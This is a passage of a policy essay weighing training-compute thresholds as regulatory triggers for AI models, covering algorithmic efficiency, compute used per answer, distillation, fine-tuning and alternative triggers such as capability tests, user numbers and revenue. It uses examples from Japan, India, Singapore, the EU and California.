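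Nothing in the main policy papers shows that Singapore or India shared the same doubt, though an official in either country may have voiced it elsewhere. Singapore gave no reason for leaving its risk threshold undefined, and India's drafters did not compare their "high capability/widely deployed" test with compute.

The best-known critic among researchers is Sara Hooker, who published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in July 2024. She considered thresholds shortsighted because they rely on a stable relationship between training compute and capability and don't account for improvements that developers make after training. Her paper appeared two months after the Japanese officials' first warning, so it can't have been their source. It was also largely a prediction, because at the time no developer had officially reported a model above the American threshold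 of 10^26 operations.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. But they cited her when they called compute a very crude proxy for risk. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a government should rely on training compute.

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a Californian bill with a compute threshold in September 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks (quoted in Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). California has still since adopted a trigger at 10^26 operations.

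### From compute to danger

Defenders of thresholds link compute to risk through capability. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its data. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage, because criminals can misuse it for more dangerous purposes and because more people rely on it, so its failures affect more of them.

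None of these connections is exact. Heim and Koessler mention tasks on which larger models did worse, although some of those results reversed with further growth, and abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well a hospital or power company can defend itself. Suppose each of the three correlations (compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk) were 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk. The overall correlation would then be:

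0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.5

The figures are only an illustration, but they show how fairly strong connections can add up to a weak one.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates training compute, concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A threshold between the two would have covered the older model and exempted the newer one, though a lower threshold would have covered both. The estimate is therefore evidence against using compute to rank frontier models, but much weaker evidence against using it to separate them from the thousands of smaller ones.

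### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding model designs and training methods that achieve the same result with fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for a particular ability halves every year. If a developer needs 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the first year, it needs 8 × 10^24 in the second and 4 × 10^24 in the third. Under the European threshold, only the first model would require a notification, although all three would have the same ability.

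Regulators could lower the compute threshold each year as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler argue that it should fall no faster than algorithms improve, because society may also get better at coping with a given ability. For example, if banks use AI to repair their software, a model that could have broken into their systems last year may be less dangerous now.

Lowering the threshold also brings in smaller developers, as cheaper chips already do even when the threshold stays the same. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the chip rental for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which they put at $7 million, would fall to $3.5 million in about two years and $1.75 million in about four. The lower price would let more developers afford such a model without making it more dangerous. They therefore suspect a misunderstanding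 in the AI Act, which lists hardware efficiency among the reasons for changing the threshold without explaining this difference.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Heim and Koessler counted only a handful of models above 10^25 FLOP in July 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos put the number at around 20 by the end of that year. A regulator that wants to cover only a few models has to raise the threshold, perhaps by tying it to a tenth of the compute used for the largest known model.

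Raising the threshold also has a drawback. If it starts at 10^25 and rises fourfold a year, while the compute needed for a given ability halves each year, then after two years the threshold is 1.6 × 10^26. An ability that needed 10^25 at the start now needs 2.5 × 10^24, one sixty-fourth of the new threshold. A rising threshold therefore suits a government that wants early notice of unprecedented models, but it will not catch models that use little compute to reach a level of capability already known to be dangerous.

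Some researchers want to account for more efficient training methods by using "effective compute", which multiplies the operations used by the gain in efficiency. If a developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP and its methods are four times as efficient as those behind an older reference model, the effective compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An early draft of the vetoed Californian bill similarly covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

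But the efficiency gain depends on which test researchers use to compare the two models, and they have not agreed on one. A developer also can't measure a model's performance before training it. Heim and Koessler recommend effective compute for companies' internal safety policies but advise regulators against using it for now.

### Computation after training

A model can also perform better when its operator spends more computation on each answer. It might reason at greater length, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Suppose a model finds a working solution to a programming problem in 5% of attempts, and a program can check each one automatically. The chance of at least one success in 60 independent attempts is:

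1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

Using more computation per answer can make a model more capable without changing its training total. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount per answer can usually replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the normal amount can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase. They caution that such estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure this effect.

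If the first estimate is right, a developer could train a model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and get results that would otherwise take 10^26. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many answers it sells. If an ordinary answer takes 10^15 operations and the developer uses a thousand times that, or 10^18, the 9.9 × 10^25 operations it saved on training are used up after about 100 million answers. A chatbot with 10 million daily users who each ask ten questions would reach that number in one day.

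A company with a popular product therefore has good reason to train the larger model, which would cross the threshold. The loophole matters more for someone who needs only a few excellent answers, such as a criminal group looking for a weakness in one hospital's software.

Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to count computation used after training too. This is hard because a developer can report its planned training run but can't know how much computation its customers will use. If it publishes the model for download, it may never find out.

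Rules on the use of models could cover some of the risks that training compute doesn't capture. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, and finds that 15 use technology that large providers already run commercially. None of the 20 would be adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself, and people who fine-tune a model can remove its safeguards. The ratings are mostly one author's judgement, since a second rater checked only seven. Ansari still considers training-compute thresholds useful for picking out models early, but not sufficient by themselves.

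### Distillation and fine-tuning

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it, and Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar kinds of reuse reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. They recommend that regulators account for this reduction when they apply a threshold.

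If a regulator multiplied a distilled model's training compute by ten, one trained with as much compute as Japan's PLaMo-100B would count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and cross the European threshold. PLaMo-100B itself would stay below it because its developer trained it from scratch. The correction would close a loophole but burden companies that build on others' work, as many developers in Japan and Singapore do to keep their costs down.

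A lighter remedy is for the regulator to ask the teacher model's developer which smaller models were derived from the teacher. If the teacher crossed the compute threshold, its developer has already notified the regulator. A government without a trigger has no such notifications to work from. The remedy also fails if the teacher was trained in a country that doesn't require its developer to report.

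Developers can also enlarge a trained model and continue training it instead of starting again. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20% to 76% less compute. A model that would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch would then take between 2.9 × 10^24 and 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so even the smallest reduction would bring it under the European threshold.

Fine-tuning uses little compute compared with what it can achieve. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after the main run can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Typical fine-tuning adds only about 1% to the compute total, so a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would reach 5.05 × 10^24. At the upper end of the estimates, it might perform like an unimproved model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

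Pistillo and Villalobos found a much smaller effect on general performance, a gain of about 2% when fine-tuning compute reaches 14.4% of the original training compute. They would count fine-tuning compute only when it exceeds 15% of the original. The two results are compatible because fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's performance on a narrow task such as mathematics while doing little for its overall abilities.

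Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run and allow for fine-tuning when setting the threshold. Regulators would look at what finished products such as ChatGPT can do, work out how much compute was used to train the underlying models, and perhaps set the threshold ten times lower as a safety margin. This is simpler to administer, and it is fair to developers as long as they all improve their models in similar ways. However, if India set its threshold at 10^24 for this reason, it would cover a model only slightly larger than Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter one.

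### Small specialised models

The hardest objection to answer concerns models built for a single scientific field. A model that designs proteins doesn't need to write essays or translate Hindi, so its developer can train it with far less compute. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models.

President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of that size would cost about $70,000. Many university departments could afford that, so this threshold would not apply only to a few rich companies.

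The scientific basis for compute thresholds is also weaker for biological tools. Researchers have measured how the performance of general-purpose models improves with compute, but they have little such evidence for biological tools, and data quality matters more there. Heim and Koessler say they are uncertain whether compute thresholds make sense in this field.

Here the case for regulating uses is stronger than the case for a compute trigger. A government can control dangerous biological materials and supervise the laboratories that handle them, whatever software the scientists use. This limits what a threshold for general-purpose models can do, but it is no reason to think the threshold fails for the models it was meant to cover.

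### What a first filter has to achieve

Heim and Koessler answer most of these objections by pointing out that a threshold is only a first filter. To see how well a crude measure does that job, suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, five of which could contribute to a disaster, and a regulator has enough staff to examine 20.

If officials choose models at random, they can expect to find one dangerous model every ten years. If 20 models exceed a compute threshold, including four of the five dangerous ones, officials who examine those 20 will find four dangerous models in a single year. Sixteen of the 20 models are not dangerous, and the threshold misses one that is, but officials still find dangerous models about 40 times as fast as they would by choosing at random.

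The same threshold would be a bad basis for a ban because it would prohibit 16 harmless models. Heim and Koessler argue that, in general, cruder measures should trigger lighter duties that are easier to reverse. Notifying a regulator takes little work for the developer of a harmless model. Regulators could also require a few precautions immediately, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, and lift them if the model turns out to be safe.

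Nobody knows the real proportions, and they could get worse. If distillation and better algorithms moved two more of the dangerous models below the threshold, officials would find only two of the five and might wrongly assume they had found nearly all of them. A regulator could check for this by testing a sample of models below the threshold every year. If dangerous abilities were as common in that sample as in models above the threshold, training compute would no longer help officials identify dangerous models.

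### The alternatives

Capability tests measure danger more directly than training compute does, and a member of Japan's working group asked for categories based on them in October 2026. But to run them, a regulator needs a trained model, access to it and specialists who know what to look for. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A company could also choose favourable tests or train its model to score badly. By contrast, a company that cuts its training compute generally gets a worse model if its methods stay the same.

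User numbers show how many people a failure could affect. Companies usually have the figures already, and officials can check them without knowing about AI. The AI Act uses them alongside compute and presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it has 10,000 registered business users. But the figures only become available after release, and nobody can reliably count the users of a model that people download and run themselves.

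A revenue threshold could be checked against a developer's accounts before a training run begins. It would also spare start-ups that cross a compute threshold only because a government subsidised their chips. But revenue is a poor measure of a model's risk. A large retailer might train a harmless model, while a venture such as Japan's Noetra could use its investors' money to train a very capable one before it has any sales.

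The vetoed Californian bill covered models whose training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer could have used up to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations without being covered. As chips got cheaper, this limit would have risen without anyone amending the law.

Case-by-case designation lets officials respond to a model that every numerical rule misses, but they first have to learn that the model exists and then gather enough evidence to defend their decision if the company disagrees. Under Japan's 2024 draft law, for example, officials might have learned from the news which models to designate, unless the final text had also required developers to notify them.

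| Trigger | What the regulator must know | Earliest point | Staff it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Planned number of operations | Before training | A few people to check estimates | Capable models trained cheaply |
| Capability tests | Results on dangerous tasks | During or after training | Specialist testers | Abilities that the tests don't reveal |
| Number of users | Users of the model or service | After release | A few people to check figures | Models in development, downloaded copies |
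| Developer revenue | Annual accounts | Before training | A few people to check accounts | New laboratories with little income |
| Designation | Enough about a model to justify a decision | When officials hear of it | Lawyers and technical experts | Models that officials don't know about |

Revenue is the only alternative available as early as compute and as easy to check, but regulators can't use it to tell that a large training run is coming. The other measures are more useful later, when officials have to decide how much to ask of a developer.

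### No trigger or a better one

The technical objections rule out a law that uses compute alone to decide which models are safe to release, as well as a compute threshold that is never updated. A duty to notify the government of very large training runs is still defensible, because it can be useful even if many of the models turn out to be harmless and some dangerous ones aren't covered.

Even if training compute measured risk perfectly, a government could have good reasons not to use a compute trigger. It may lack the staff to read the resulting notifications, or it may get the same information from another country.

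A government that does want a trigger can use these objections to design it. Officials should be able to change the threshold without new legislation, as India's IT ministry can with its threshold for large social networks. Heim and Koessler suggest that officials consider a change every couple of months. Since companies plan training runs well in advance, a new threshold should apply only to runs that have not begun. Officials also need a rule for distilled models and the power to designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

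How a law combines its criteria matters as much as the threshold it sets. Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability tests to catch the most capable models and user numbers to catch the most widely used ones. Japan's planned law would reportedly cover only models with both high performance and enough users in Japan. If officials count each model's users separately, a model will meet the user condition only after its release, and Japan will not get the early warning that is the main advantage of measuring compute.
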